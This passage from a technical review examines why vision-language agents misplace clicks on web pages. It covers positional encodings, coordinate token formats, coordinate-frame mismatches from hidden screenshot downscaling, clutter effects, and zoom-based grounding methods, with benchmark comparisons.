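On the shrunken shopping page, the same product's "Add" button one row down is about five patches away, which turns the fastest height pair by about 14°. The next button to the right is more than six patches away but turns the fastest width pair by only 0.8°. Real models have more pairs and other values of b, but the order is the same. One would therefore expect such a model to confuse columns more often than rows.

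In *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether interleaving helps. They trained models from scratch on web pages and scored them on ScreenSpot-Pro's desktop screenshots. A model with one position number per token scored 26.8%, one with the original MRoPE 29.2% and one with the interleaved version 29.4%. Separate codes for rows and columns added 2.4 points, and interleaving them added another 0.2, or about three items out of 1,581. That is far less than the 2.6-point variation Yuan and colleagues saw between random seeds. The imbalance is real in the mathematics, but these results are weak evidence that it misplaces many clicks. The test might also have missed the effect, since a hit rate doesn't separate horizontal errors from vertical ones. Qwen3-VL's developers independently adopted nearly the same change and gave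 long videos as their reason.

MRoPE has a second peculiarity. It gives words a height and a width too, although a word in the instruction has no place on the screen. The attention between the word "Add" and each of the forty identical buttons therefore differs slightly according to where the button is. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, prove that no single assignment of positions can remove this effect and keep the useful codes between patches. For a word x and patches a and b at positions p_x, p_a and p_b,

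R(p_b − p_a) = R(p_a − p_x)ᵀ R(p_b − p_x)

If the word has the same relation to both patches, the two rotations on the right cancel, and the distance between the patches becomes zero.

One method gives image patches one set of position codes for attention with words and another for attention with each other. The codes between patches helped with precise grounding, while the codes between words and patches added little and sometimes lowered scores. A model seems to locate a button mainly from how the patches relate to each other.

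### Writing the coordinates

The language model writes its answer one token at a time, and many models write a number digit by digit. The centre of the heart in the shrunken image is (681, 360), so such a model writes 6, then 8, then 1, and then the digits of 360. Each digit depends on the ones before it. A wrong first digit moves the click by a hundred pixels or more, and a wrong last digit moves it by nine at most.

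Writing coordinates as digits also makes neighbouring points look unrelated. The shrunken "Add" button runs from 597 to 663 horizontally, so 599 and 600 both hit it, yet they have no digit in common. If the model's first digit is 5, only 597, 598 and 599 hit the button, while a first digit of 6 leaves more than sixty values that do.

Ordinary training raises the probability of the exact digits in the annotation, so a point elsewhere on the right button counts as an error, just like a point on the wrong button. *GUI-Actor* (2025) lists this among its objections to having models write out coordinates. Some developers reduce the penalty for numbers close to the annotated one.

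Other designs change the tokens. The models in *GroundAnything* replace digits with a thousand special tokens, one for each value from 0 to 999. On a page 1920 pixels wide, one step of that scale is about two pixels, which is fine enough for the heart. Restoring ordinary digits lowered the average score across the paper's tests by 1.43 points for the version that writes tokens in order, and by 5.68 for the version that fills in many tokens at once. *Hi-Token* (2026) has separate tokens for the hundreds, tens and ones of each axis, so a 6 in the hundreds place is a different token from a 6 in the ones place. *PhysMoE* (2026) writes the whole point as one token, whose vector comes from the vision encoder's table of positions.

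The model in *ToolTok* (2026) moves the cursor with tokens for steps of 500, 150 and 30 pixels in each direction, instead of outputting numbers. The shortest step is almost twice the width of the heart at full size. To move the cursor 10 pixels, the model would have to go 510 pixels one way in five steps, then 500 back in one.

*GroundAnything* reports a small loss for a model that writes its output in order, which suggests that writing coordinates as digits is a minor handicap by itself. The harder part is working out the correct coordinates.

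### The patch-to-pixel problem

The model represents the heart's column as a set of rotation angles and must convert them into the text "681". Wang and colleagues call this translation the core bottleneck in grounding. The input doesn't include a mapping from angles to numbers, so the model has to learn it from examples, which cover only the screen sizes in its training data. If no training image was wider than 1440 pixels, the model has never had to connect the sixtieth column with a number near 1,700.

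Models that write coordinates on a scale of 0 to 1000 have a related problem. They never have to write an unfamiliar number, but the coordinate for a given column changes with the width of the image. The left edge of column 24 is at about 467 on a screenshot 1440 pixels wide and at 175 on one 3840 pixels wide.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to put a ruler in the input. They insert a short row of extra tokens before the image. Each token contains a pixel coordinate as text and has the same position code as the row and column that begin at that pixel. The model can find the marker whose code matches the target's patch, copy its number and add a correction. With a marker at every s-th patch and patches p pixels wide, the correction never exceeds

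b = s × p

They set s to 8, which limits corrections to 224 pixels when patches are 28 pixels wide. For the heart's horizontal position, the model would copy 672 from the marker at column 24 and add 9. For the vertical position, it would copy 224 from the marker at row 8 and add 136. The limit stays the same on a larger screen, so the model doesn't need to learn larger corrections. The shopping page needs only seven markers, since the same ones serve for rows and columns.

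Wang and colleagues' model scored 37.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro with the ruler and 34.6% when trained the same way without it, a difference of 2.6 points, or about 41 of the 1,581 items. In the models trained from scratch, the ruler added 2.7 points. Wang and colleagues report a larger improvement, from 31.1% to 37.2%, but 31.1% is the score of UGround-V1-7B, which other researchers trained on the same data from an older base model. That data is UGround, an existing set of about 8 million annotated elements on 775,000 web screenshots. Wang and colleagues trained on nothing else, so the gain needed no new annotations.

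The benefit was smaller on ordinary screens. The score on the web part of ScreenSpot-v2 rose from 92.5% to 93.2% for text targets and from 79.9% to 81.6% for icons. That fits the explanation, since the ruler should help most on unfamiliar screenshot sizes, and ScreenSpot-Pro's screenshots are larger than those in the training data.

Wang and colleagues also varied the spacing between markers and found no consistent difference. This result fits less well with the idea that the model copies a number and adds a correction, because closer markers would make the corrections smaller and so should help. The ruler may help in some simpler way, for example by showing the size of the image.

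### Attention on the target, coordinates elsewhere

If translation into numbers is the weak point, a model's internal signals should sometimes locate a target that its written answer misses. Li, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested this with the Pointing Game, a method in *How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs*. They asked a model where to click to carry out an instruction and recorded the attention from the instruction's last token to every patch. For each layer, they averaged this attention over the attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own attention), stretched the result to the size of the screenshot and found the point with the most attention. The layer scored a hit if that point lay inside the correct box.

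The table compares the written answers of Gemma-3-12B, an open general-purpose model, with three ways of counting the layers. SigLip-400M is a much simpler model that matches images with captions and cannot write coordinates.

| Measure | Gemma-3-12B, ScreenSpot | SigLip-400M, ScreenSpot | Gemma-3-12B, ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written coordinates | 9.59% | None | 0.06% |
| Average over all layers | 9.30% | 1.58% | 0.10% |
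| One fixed layer | 29.01% | 2.12% | 0.44% |
| Any layer | 47.56% | 24.92% | 1.71% |

The last row's "any layer" score for attention is almost five times the score for the written answer, but it is inflated because the model gets one guess per layer and needs only one to be right. If forty layers each had an independent 2% chance of hitting the target, at least one would hit it 55% of the time. SigLip shows the same effect, with its layers hitting 1.58% of targets on average while at least one layer hits in a quarter of cases. An agent couldn't use this signal, because it would have to already know where the target is to pick the right layer.

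The fixed layer is a better measure. Li and colleagues chose layer 18 for Gemma-3-12B by experiment, which may inflate its scores somewhat, but it scored higher than the written answers on all four of their tests, and three times as high on ScreenSpot. This is fair evidence that a model can attend to the right place and still write the wrong numbers, although some of the low written score may come from numbers in the wrong scale. It is weak evidence about current models, which score far higher than 9.59% on such screenshots. Only some of these screenshots show web pages.

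Even the most generous count reached only 1.71% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which Li and colleagues attribute to the shrinking of very large screenshots. On these screenshots, the model's attention contains almost no location information to turn into coordinates, so a better way of writing the coordinates would not help.

### Grids drawn on the screenshot

Li and colleagues also tried to close the gap without any training, by drawing reference marks on the screenshot. The simplest version adds an eight-by-eight array of dots, each labelled with its coordinates. Another adds scales along the four edges and a grid with lines 100 units apart. These marks serve the same purpose in the image as Wang and colleagues' ruler does in the token sequence, and they work with commercial models whose internals are not accessible.

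In the third version, Mark-Grid, the software draws an eight-by-eight grid of numbered cells on the screenshot, and the model names the cells that contain the target's left, top, right and bottom edges instead of giving coordinates. On the shopping page, each cell would measure 240 by 135 pixels, as wide as one product and not quite as high. The software then enlarges the chosen region, draws a new grid on it and prompts the model again.

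On ScreenSpot, Gemma-3-12B's score rose from 9.59% to 16.04% with the dots, 26.34% with the axes and grid, and 32.00% with Mark-Grid. GPT-4o's score rose from 20.83% to 24.61%, 45.75% and 62.03%, respectively. Much of the gain from the axes and grid to Mark-Grid may come from the enlarged second look, so that gain does not measure the effect of numbered cells alone.

The marks have drawbacks. Li and colleagues tried grid spacings of 50, 100, 150 and 200 with one model, and 100 worked best. Closer lines probably begin to cover the page, which is a bigger problem on crowded pages. Mark-Grid also needs two replies for each click, and with Gemini-3.1-Pro the average time per item rose from 7 to 27 seconds.

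### Selecting patches instead of writing numbers

Since attention often falls on the target, a model could use it directly as the answer. GUI-Actor, developed at Microsoft with two universities, replaces the coordinates in the model's reply with a special token. A small added network compares that token's vector z with a vector z_i for each of the M merged patches and turns the results into weights that sum to 1:

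a_i = exp(zᵀz_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(zᵀz_j / √d)

The patches with the highest weights mark where to click. In training, every patch that overlaps the correct box counts equally as correct, so the model can choose any part of a large button.

This scheme can miss small targets. The heart overlaps two patches, and both count equally, although the heart fills 15% of one and 3% of the other. Clicking the centre of the upper patch would miss the heart by about five pixels on the full-size page, and clicking the centre of the lower one would miss it by sixteen, so only a point between the two centres would hit it. GUI-Actor can also pass its candidates to a second model, which checks each one using the screenshot with a red circle drawn at that place. With a base model of 3 billion parameters, this check raised GUI-Actor's ScreenSpot-Pro score from 42.2% to 45.9%.

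Wang and Huang's Seg2Click keeps the idea of marking a region but predicts it pixel by pixel, and clicks the centre of the largest connected area. They compared the three formats on the same small base model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with the same data:

| Form of the answer | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written coordinates | 86.48% | 88.92% | 42.76% |
| Patches (GUI-Actor) | 87.26% | 89.47% | 39.41% |
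| Pixels (Seg2Click) | 87.42% | 89.94% | 44.28% |

On ordinary screens, the three methods score within about a point of each other. On the small targets of ScreenSpot-Pro, choosing patches did worse than writing numbers, as the heart example suggests. The pixel version beat written coordinates by 1.5 points (24 of 1,581 items), a gap small enough that a different random seed could change it. Wang and Huang designed Seg2Click and trained the GUI-Actor version themselves, so the comparison may favor Seg2Click.

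Other researchers have tried to improve how the model chooses patches. *V2P* (2026) trains the model to suppress attention to the background and concentrate it at the centre of the target element. *MolmoPoint* (2026) selects a patch and then uses further tokens to refine the point. *GUI-AIMA* (2025) trains the model's existing attention instead of adding a separate network. Its 3-billion-parameter version scored 61.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro after training on about 101,000 screenshots, while a GUI-Actor of the same size scored 42.2% after training on about a million. GUI-AIMA's design also allows a second, zoomed-in look, which may account for part of the difference.

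The choice of model affects click accuracy more than the form in which the model gives the click's location. In Wang and Huang's experiments, going from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters added 10.9 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, seven times the gain from switching from written coordinates to pixels. Their largest model reached 55.2%. GPT-6 Astra, whose clicks reach the agent's software as ordinary coordinates, scored about 93%.

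## When is the model right and the click still wrong?

A pair of coordinates identifies a point only if you know the coordinate frame, meaning the scale of the numbers. The common frames are screen pixels, the pixels of a resized image, and a grid from 0 to 1000 in each direction. If the model gives coordinates in one frame and the agent's software interprets them in another, clicks land in the wrong place all over the page, however accurate the model is.

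### Clicks at three quarters of the distance

*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) traces one agent's misplaced clicks to a mismatch in image size. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and entered a contest to find answers on live websites, took screenshots of 1920 by 1080 pixels. The API, the online service through which the agent reached the model, shrank each screenshot to about 1440 by 810, and the model gave its coordinates in pixels of the smaller image. Han had started from code that the organisers gave every team, which was meant for a different model, UI-TARS-1.5. Its conversion left coordinates on a screenshot of this size almost unchanged, so every click landed at three quarters of its intended distance from the left and top edges.

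On the shopping page, the "Add" button of the second-cheapest kettle has its centre at (840, 480), which is (630, 360) in the shrunken image. A model that answers (630, 360) is correct. The software then clicks (630, 360) on the full page, which is 210 pixels too far left and 120 too high, in the upper part of the neighbouring product. The shift grows with distance from the top left corner. The click would still land on the intended "Add" button only if the button's centre were within 176 pixels of the left edge and 64 of the top, and none of the forty is that close. No click could reach the right or bottom quarter of the screen, which together make up 44% of its area.

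This looks like bad reasoning because the agent clicks empty space, sees no result and tries again. Han found the cause by looking at all the clicks together. Of 1,312 clicks in the first full run, none fell to the right of x = 1440 or below y = 810, and in two tasks the intended coordinates were 4/3 of the clicked ones. Han then sent the model an artificial image with six markers at known positions. At 1920 by 1080, the model's coordinates had to be multiplied by 1.324 horizontally and 1.350 vertically to match the markers. At 1440 by 810, the factors were 1.010 and 0.993, so the model did not aim short at every image size.

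The repair was to shrink each screenshot before sending it, so that its size was known, and to scale the answer back up:

x_screen = x_model × (screen width / width of the image sent)

The same rule applies to y. On a film search page, the model answered (284, 396) for the filter "Movie". Multiplying both coordinates by 4/3 gave (379, 528), which was on the filter. This correction brought the clicks within 1 to 5 pixels of three targets that the agent had missed by 122 to 189.

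The number of completed tasks rose from 8 to 20 out of 24, and every task that had worked before still worked. The share of tasks that ran out of steps fell from 67% to 4%. The new version contained other changes as well, so the twelve extra successes can't all be attributed to the conversion. Han attributes most of the gain to it, because misplaced clicks had kept the tasks looping. That is plausible, though any change that frees a stuck agent would also reduce the number of tasks that run out of steps. The old version could also go straight to web addresses, which inflated its score, so the true gain may be larger. The three remeasured targets are a very small sample, but they test the conversion directly.

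Jahin and Parvez (2026), in *GUI-PRIMITIVES*, found that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google APIs all shrink large screenshots without telling the caller and return coordinates for the smaller image. On ScreenSpot-Pro's desktop screenshots, they had to rescale 1,297 of 1,581 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 1,500 from GPT-5. They warn that scores on that test come out far too low without this step. They give Anthropic's limit as 1568 pixels on the longer side, whereas Han measured about 1440 with a different Claude model and a different connection, so copying a limit from someone else's code is risky. Jahin and Parvez also now shrink the images before sending them.

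### Answers on a grid from 0 to 1000

Sometimes the image isn't shrunk, but the model gives coordinates in an unexpected frame. *PointerBench* gave every general-purpose model the same prompt, which asked for absolute pixels on a 1024 by 768 screenshot and ruled out normalized coordinates. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8 Max still mostly answered on a grid from 0 to 1000. Sacco and colleagues then multiplied the horizontal coordinates by 1024/1000 and the vertical ones by 768/1000, and scored the answers again.

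| Model | Hit rate as answered | Hit rate after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.1% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 2.8% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 1.5% | 31.9% |

On a screen of this shape, the mismatch is almost entirely vertical. A target at the centre, (512, 384), becomes (500, 500) on the grid. Read as pixels, that point is 12 pixels too far left and 116 too low. For any target more than about 590 pixels down, the vertical coordinate exceeds 768 and the point falls off the screen.

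After conversion, Gemini 3.7 Flash would come third, behind Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 and just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. A wide gap remains between the three models after conversion, so it does not explain every miss.

Of the 37 systems in the full ranking, 22 scored 10.2% or less, and Sacco and colleagues converted the answers of only these three. Some of the other 19 are probably poor at the task, and some probably used another frame, but the published scores are not enough to tell which are which. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, got 0.2%, slightly less than a program that always clicks the centre.

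Sacco and colleagues made the test easier for the models trained for grounding by running each with its own prompt and converting its answers from its own coordinate frame. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 50.7% this way, whereas the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B, in a version that reasons before answering, scored 2.1% with the common prompt. The gap between these scores reflects the prompts more than the models. The difference in treatment doesn't explain the Claude and GPT models' lead over the grounding models, because it favoured the grounding models.

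### The model's failure or the test's?

Sacco and colleagues keep the low scores as the official ones because, in their view, an agent should be able to execute a prediction directly. This is reasonable because the prompt was explicit, the leading Claude and GPT models followed it, and a developer who swaps one model for another in existing software would see the same misplaced clicks.

A mismatched coordinate frame arguably shouldn't count as a grounding error, because one multiplication corrects it and anyone who builds an agent around a model can look up the model's frame. A test that omits the multiplication measures whether the model follows a format, but reports the result as grounding. *MedSPOT* (2026), a test on clinical software, by contrast converts the coordinates from each model's own frame. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), which uses Android screenshots, names a suitable frame in each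 prompt: 705 by 1567 for Claude, the screenshot's real pixels for UI-TARS, and 1000 by 1000 for most others.

If the model always answers on the grid, one line of code can convert its answers to pixels. If it switches between grid and pixel coordinates from one reply to the next, no fixed conversion works, because (600, 400) is a valid point in both. Gemini 3.7 Flash must have used the grid in at least three quarters of its answers to reach 78.1% after conversion, but the remaining misses could include some answers in pixels. The converted score is the better measure of the narrower skill of finding a button on a page.

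The official score better reflects how a model performs with software that nobody has adapted to it. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 55 desktop tasks and varied only the software around them. One setup took coordinates on a grid from 0 to 999, and another took them in pixels. Qwen3.8 Flash Next scored 81.6 out of 100 with the grid and 28.9 with pixels, while Kimi K3 scored 32.7 with the grid and 87.7 with pixels.

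Zhao and colleagues warn against attributing the result to the frame alone. With pixels, the model also had to call a separate function for each kind of action and write each coordinate as a plain whole number. In one task, Qwen3.8 Flash Next put its numbers in lists, the software rejected three attempts in a row, and the task ended before the first click. Repeated format errors like this ended 20 of the 55 tasks with pixels and 2 with the grid. Another 16 tasks with pixels ran out of steps, which could result from misplaced clicks or many other faults.

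Format errors are easy to catch. When Zhao and colleagues sent the model an error message, it produced a valid reply within three attempts in 98.7% of cases. A click in the wrong coordinate frame triggers no error message, because its coordinates are well formed and usually lie on the screen.

### Gemini's jump from 12% to 95%

The same mismatch may explain a large gain from drawing grids over screenshots. Li and colleagues report that Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 11.72% on ScreenSpot-v2 when it wrote coordinates directly and 95.20% with Mark-Grid, in which it names numbered cells. They credit the step-by-step narrowing of the search and do not discuss coordinate frames. The coordinate-frame explanation is a conjecture that no source confirms.

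The evidence for a mismatch between coordinate frames is fairly strong. Cell numbers mean the same thing in every frame, so Mark-Grid would remove a mismatch completely. The two other kinds of marks, which still require coordinates, raised Gemini-3.1-Pro only to 18.75% and 21.88%. The same model scored 0.2% in *PointerBench*, where the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash answered on the grid. It also seems unlikely that a model that finds 95% of targets after one closer look would miss nearly all of them without it.

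The scales along the edges in Li and colleagues' version with axes should have shown the model which frame to use. With the axes, Gemini-2.5-Flash rose from 5.66% to 56.37%, as one would expect if the scales corrected its frame, but Gemini-3.1-Pro barely changed, which fits that explanation less well. Part of the gain probably also comes from Mark-Grid's enlarged second look.

The two scores may cover different items. The percentages match 15 hits out of 128 and 1,211 out of 1,272, and the separate figures for phone, desktop and web screenshots add up to the same totals. Chance could not produce a gap of 83 points, even with a sample as small as 128. Multiplying each stored x-coordinate by the screenshot's width over 1000 and each y-coordinate by its height over 1000, then scoring the answers again, would settle the question in minutes.

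### Clicks that land and do nothing

A click can also reach the right pixel and still fail. If the shopping page's "Sort by price" control were a native dropdown, the standard menu that browsers supply, the browser would draw its list of options outside the page. *ScaleCUA* (2025) reports that Playwright and Selenium, two common programs for controlling browsers, leave such lists and browser dialogs out of their screenshots. After a correct click, the model would not see the list, and a second click would close it. Han's agent clicked one dropdown nine times and then gave up.

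The usual remedy is a separate action in which the model gives the menu's position and the option's name, and the software finds the element in the DOM and sets the option. Even an agent that works from pixels therefore needs the DOM for some controls. Han's version accepts near matches, so "Vietnam" matches "Viet Nam". The prompt in *Avenir-Web* (2026) forbids clicking on these menus and requires the model to use such an action.

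Iframes cause a similar problem, because some embedded charts and document viewers don't respond to mouse clicks from the agent's software. In a scripted test, Han sent three mouse clicks to a frame near the bottom of the window, and nothing happened. One click event sent directly to the element inside the frame worked. No model chose where to click, so the failure cannot have been a grounding error.

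The software's report to the model can be wrong too. Han's agent compared the page before and after each action and told the model if nothing had changed. At first it checked only the main page, so it reported "no detectable change" after a click that had worked inside an iframe, and the model abandoned a correct action. With both problems fixed, the agent completed a task on an embedded dashboard that it had failed in every earlier run.

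Typing can fail in a similar way, because keystrokes go to whichever element is active. After a slightly misplaced click, the text ends up in the wrong field or nowhere. The model was also told that a line break would press Enter, but the contest's code never pressed it. This affected 79 of 356 typing actions.

Han's contest score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100 over four entries with the same model. The first entry already included the coordinate conversion and the dropdown action, so the 26-point gain came from later changes, such as the iframe repair, a higher step limit and retries after failed calls to the model. Some of the gain came from finishing more tasks before time ran out, so it doesn't measure how much the clicks improved.

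*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 2,910 short tasks built around web components such as date pickers, menus and tables, and classifies 8,864 failed runs of five models. In 19.9% the agent lost a temporary state, for example because a menu closed before it chose an option, and in 11.6% it never pressed a final button such as "Apply". The agent failed to reach the target, or acted on the wrong one of several similar elements, in only 11.2%. A language model that read one system's failures put that last share at 31.6%, so the numbers depend heavily on who does the labelling. Even by the higher count, two thirds of the failures had another main cause. In the first count, though, a fifth were sliders and meters set to the wrong value, which is also a spatial error. The failed runs include some by agents that chose elements by number and wrote no coordinates.

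### Reading published scores

A published hit rate depends on the image size, the prompt and the coordinate conversion as well as the model. In Guan and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash completed 85.4% of the tasks using coordinates alone. In *PointerBench*, the later Gemini 3.5 Flash hit 1.5% of its targets. The tests differ in difficulty, but hardly enough to explain that gap, so the software in the first test probably handled Gemini's coordinate frame correctly.

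Coordinate conversion errors almost always lower a score, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. An excellent model may score 3% on the small targets in ScreenSpot-Pro because of a wrong conversion, but no model reaches 93% that way. Jahin and Parvez recommend that researchers state whether their software corrects for hidden shrinking of the image. The size of the image sent and the coordinate frame requested in the prompt are just as useful to a reader, and are worth checking when a strong model scores about as well as clicking the centre every time.

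Scarce annotations don't explain Han's misplaced clicks. The model's answers were already within a few pixels of the target, so more training data would not have corrected the clicks. A mismatch in coordinate scale can also make training look more effective than it is. Suppose a general-purpose model scores 5% because it answers on the wrong scale, then reaches 50% after training on thousands of labelled screenshots. Some of the gain may come from learning the right scale rather than from getting better at finding elements. A fair comparison would first convert the untrained model's answers to the right scale.

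## Why do crowded pages make clicks less accurate?

Models miss more often on crowded pages even when the agent's software handles coordinates correctly, because crowding combines several difficulties. On the shopping page, the heart icons are small, the forty "Add" buttons look the same, and the model has to find its target among about two hundred pictures, titles, prices and buttons. Most real pages have all three difficulties, so a low score on a crowded page doesn't show which one caused the misses.

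### Clutter on web pages

Guan and colleagues provide the best evidence from web pages. Their component tasks run on working pages built for the test, and each task has a fixed level of clutter and spacing. With medium clutter, the completion rate fell by 14.3 percentage points for agents that saw only a screenshot and clicked by coordinates, but by only 0.2 points for agents that also received the accessibility tree and chose elements by number. GPT-5.4's completion rate when clicking by coordinates fell from 86.1% without clutter to 72.6% with it. Compact spacing lowered the completion rate by 13.6 points for the coordinate agents and 4.5 points for the others.

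Clutter seems to affect how well agents turn an image of the page into click coordinates much more than how well they plan. The cluttered pages had different tasks from the uncluttered ones, and those tasks might be harder, but agents with the accessibility tree did the same tasks and their scores barely dropped. The scores count finished tasks, some of which involve sliders or several clicks, so they are not hit rates for individual clicks.

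*AutoGUI-v2* (2026), a test on phone, desktop and web screenshots, seems at first to contradict this. It measures crowding by counting the elements whose centres lie in a window around the target that is three times the target's width and height. When the targets were whole regions such as toolbars, seven of eleven models did better on the most crowded third of the items than on the least crowded third. OS-Atlas-7B rose from 47.2% to 72.9%, while GLM-4.5V fell from 87.3% to 81.2%.

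The way crowding is measured probably explains much of this. Larger targets get larger windows, which include more neighbours, and larger targets are also easier to hit. The count also ignores lookalikes outside the window. For the second-cheapest kettle's "Add" button, the window is 264 pixels wide and 96 high. It contains the heart but none of the other 39 "Add" buttons, so this page would count as sparse.

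Prominent elements can also draw clicks away. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) changed how one item looked on web pages and recorded how often agents clicked it. High-contrast backgrounds raised the click rate by an average of 11.7% across seven colours. Enlarging the item's card from 0.8 to 1.5 times its normal scale raised the rate by 20%, and items near the top of the page got more clicks than those further down. The experiment measured which items agents prefer, so it does not show that a large banner would make a model miss a button it had already decided to click.

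No published study appears to vary only the number of elements on a real web page and count the hits.

### Small targets and lookalikes

A small target is hard to hit even on an empty page. Suppose a model's clicks scatter around the target's centre with a standard deviation of 8 pixels both horizontally and vertically. About 95% of them would land on the 32-pixel-high "Add" button, but only about 47% would land on the 16-pixel heart.

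*Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) uses a test from psychology to separate the effect of the number of elements from the effect of their similarity. Each display contains 4, 8, 16 or 32 items, and the model has to report whether a target is among them. In some displays, one feature such as colour sets the target apart. In others, the target shares each feature with some other items and only the combination is unique, as with a red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical bars.

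Every model stayed close to perfect with up to 32 items when a single feature identified the target. When only the combination of features was unique, accuracy fell as items were added, steeply for GPT-4o and o4-mini and gently for a mid-sized model that reasoned before answering. The displays were artificial and the models did not have to click, but the results suggest that extra elements do the most harm when they resemble the target. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), which did not use interfaces either, also found that accuracy fell with more distractors and with more confusing ones.

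By this reasoning, a model should easily find a single red "Sale" button among two hundred elements. The "Add" button for the second-cheapest kettle is harder to find than anything in the displays, because nothing about the button itself sets it apart. The model has to identify it by the name and price beside it.

### Zooming as a test

Zooming can distinguish some of these causes. Software crops the screenshot around the target, enlarges the crop and gives it to the model with the same instruction. If the model misses the target on the full screenshot but hits it on the crop, it was able to recognise the target but failed to pick it out on the full screenshot.

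*Spatially Stable GUI Grounding via Zoom Consistency Loss* (ICML 2026) argues from controlled experiments that models understand the target's appearance well enough but lack a stable focus on it when the screenshot is large and cluttered. The paper calls this weakness spatial instability.

One remedy is to add a zoom consistency loss during training. The model predicts where to click on both the full screenshot and a zoomed crop of it, and the loss penalises any disagreement between the two predictions. If the model clicks the right "Add" button in the crop but the next product's button on the full page, training pushes the two predictions closer together. After training, the model needs to process the screenshot only once.

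The loss raised the score on ScreenSpot-Pro by 3.80 points, or about 60 of its 1,581 items, and the paper also reports gains on other tests. The ScreenSpot-Pro gain is only somewhat larger than the 2.6 points by which Yuan and colleagues saw scores vary with the random seed. Agreement does not guarantee a correct answer, since a model can choose the same wrong button in both pictures.

In *MVP*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured this instability by adding a 28-pixel border to each ScreenSpot-Pro screenshot, which shifts everything slightly and hides nothing. They compared GTA1-7B's clicks with and without the border. The border turned hits into misses on 7.3% of the items and misses into hits on 7.8%. At least one of the two clicks was right on 57.5% of the items, compared with 49.8% for the original screenshot. The click moved by 193 pixels on average, far more than the width of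 most targets, though a few very long jumps could produce that average. It moved farther on larger screenshots and for smaller targets.

The supplement to *MVP* (2026) reports two controls. In the first, placing one coloured shape, such as a triangle, on the screenshot changed the result on about 11% of the items for GTA1-7B and 7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The border and random noise each changed slightly more results, so one extra element seems to disturb these models no more than other small changes do. In the second, GTA1-7B was asked the same question five times about an unchanged screenshot. At least one answer was right on 52.4% of the items, compared with 70.2% for five different views, so random variation in the answers explains little of the gain.

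### What else a crop changes

A crop narrows the model's focus and also shows the target at a higher effective resolution. When the full shopping page is shrunk to 1440 pixels wide, the heart is 12 pixels wide. In a 960-by-540-pixel crop enlarged to the same width, it is 24. A model whose clicks scatter by the same number of pixels in both images would therefore scatter half as much on the real page. If its scatter there fell from 8 pixels to 4, it would hit the heart 91% of the time instead of 47%.

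The crop also reduces the number of whole "Add" buttons from forty to nine when it is centred on the second-cheapest kettle's button. A second crop, half as wide and half as high, contains one whole button and halves of two others. If the software used the answer key to place these crops, they would also reveal most of the answer.

The *MVP* supplement helps to separate these effects. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro from the full screenshot. Combining its answers for screenshots with added borders raised the score to 60.2%, and combining its answers for enlarged crops instead raised it to 65.3%. Adding borders doesn't enlarge the target or remove rivals, so about half of the gain from crops seems to come from averaging out instability. The other half could come from higher resolution, fewer rivals or both.

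Much of the gain from zooming on very large screenshots is probably due to resolution. ZoomClick, a zoom method described below, raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score by 18.1 points on ScreenSpot-Pro but by only 2.6 on UI-Vision, whose screenshots are at most 1920 by 1080. Two other models gained about half as much on UI-Vision as on ScreenSpot-Pro, or a little more. The comparison is rough because the tests also differ in their instructions, but it suggests that zooming would help an agent less in an ordinary browser window than on ScreenSpot-Pro.

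Measurements inside a model also support the idea that its focus is unstable. In *One Forward Beats Two*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured, in each layer of Qwen3-VL-4B, how strongly each part of a screenshot responds to the instruction. In the best middle layer, the five strongest regions included the target on 93.5% of ScreenSpot-Pro's items, yet the model clicked correctly on only 53.1%. Averaged over four tests, the strongest region covered the target 69.0% of the time in the middle layers and 14.0% of the time in the last layer.

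Five regions give the model five chances to include the right "Add" button, and a region that covers it may cover its neighbours too. An intervention in the same study gives better evidence. Strengthening the model's attention to the regions it had picked out raised accuracy on all four tests, by up to 2.2 points, while strengthening its attention to random regions had little effect or lowered accuracy. The gain is small compared with the forty-point gap.

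Liu and colleagues then built InnerZoom, which feeds the vision encoder's finer, unmerged vectors for the likely target region into the later layers. It beat a model that processed a real crop in a second pass by 1.3 points on average. Because the unmerged vectors hold more local detail than the merged ones, this result does not separate the effect of focus from that of resolution either.

### How the zoom methods work

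An agent does not know where the target is, so a practical method has to choose its own crop. *Zoom in, Click out* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents ZoomClick, which works with existing models and needs no training. The model first predicts a click point for the full screenshot and one for each of its four quarters. Zooming starts from the quarter point closest to the full-screenshot point if the two are within a set distance, and otherwise from the full-screenshot point.

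The software then cuts a window half as wide and half as high around the chosen point, and the model predicts again. This continues for a set number of rounds or until the window reaches a minimum size. Two successive halvings scored 63.9%, compared with 62.1% for a single cut to a quarter of the width and height, probably because the model could correct its prediction between cuts. The best minimum window size was 1024 pixels for Qwen3-VL-32B and 384 for UI-Venus-7B. Jiang and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models need more of the surrounding page, whereas models specialized for grounding were trained on tightly framed elements.

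Comparing the full page with its quarters suits an instruction that names its target, such as "select eraser tool". It would suit the kettle task less well, because each quarter shows only some of the kettles, and the second-cheapest kettle in a quarter may not be the second-cheapest on the page.

Pei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdaZoom-GUI*, zoom only when the target seems small. Their model returns a box of width w and height h along with its point, and the software takes a second look if

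(w < α and h < β) or (h < α and w < β), with α < β.

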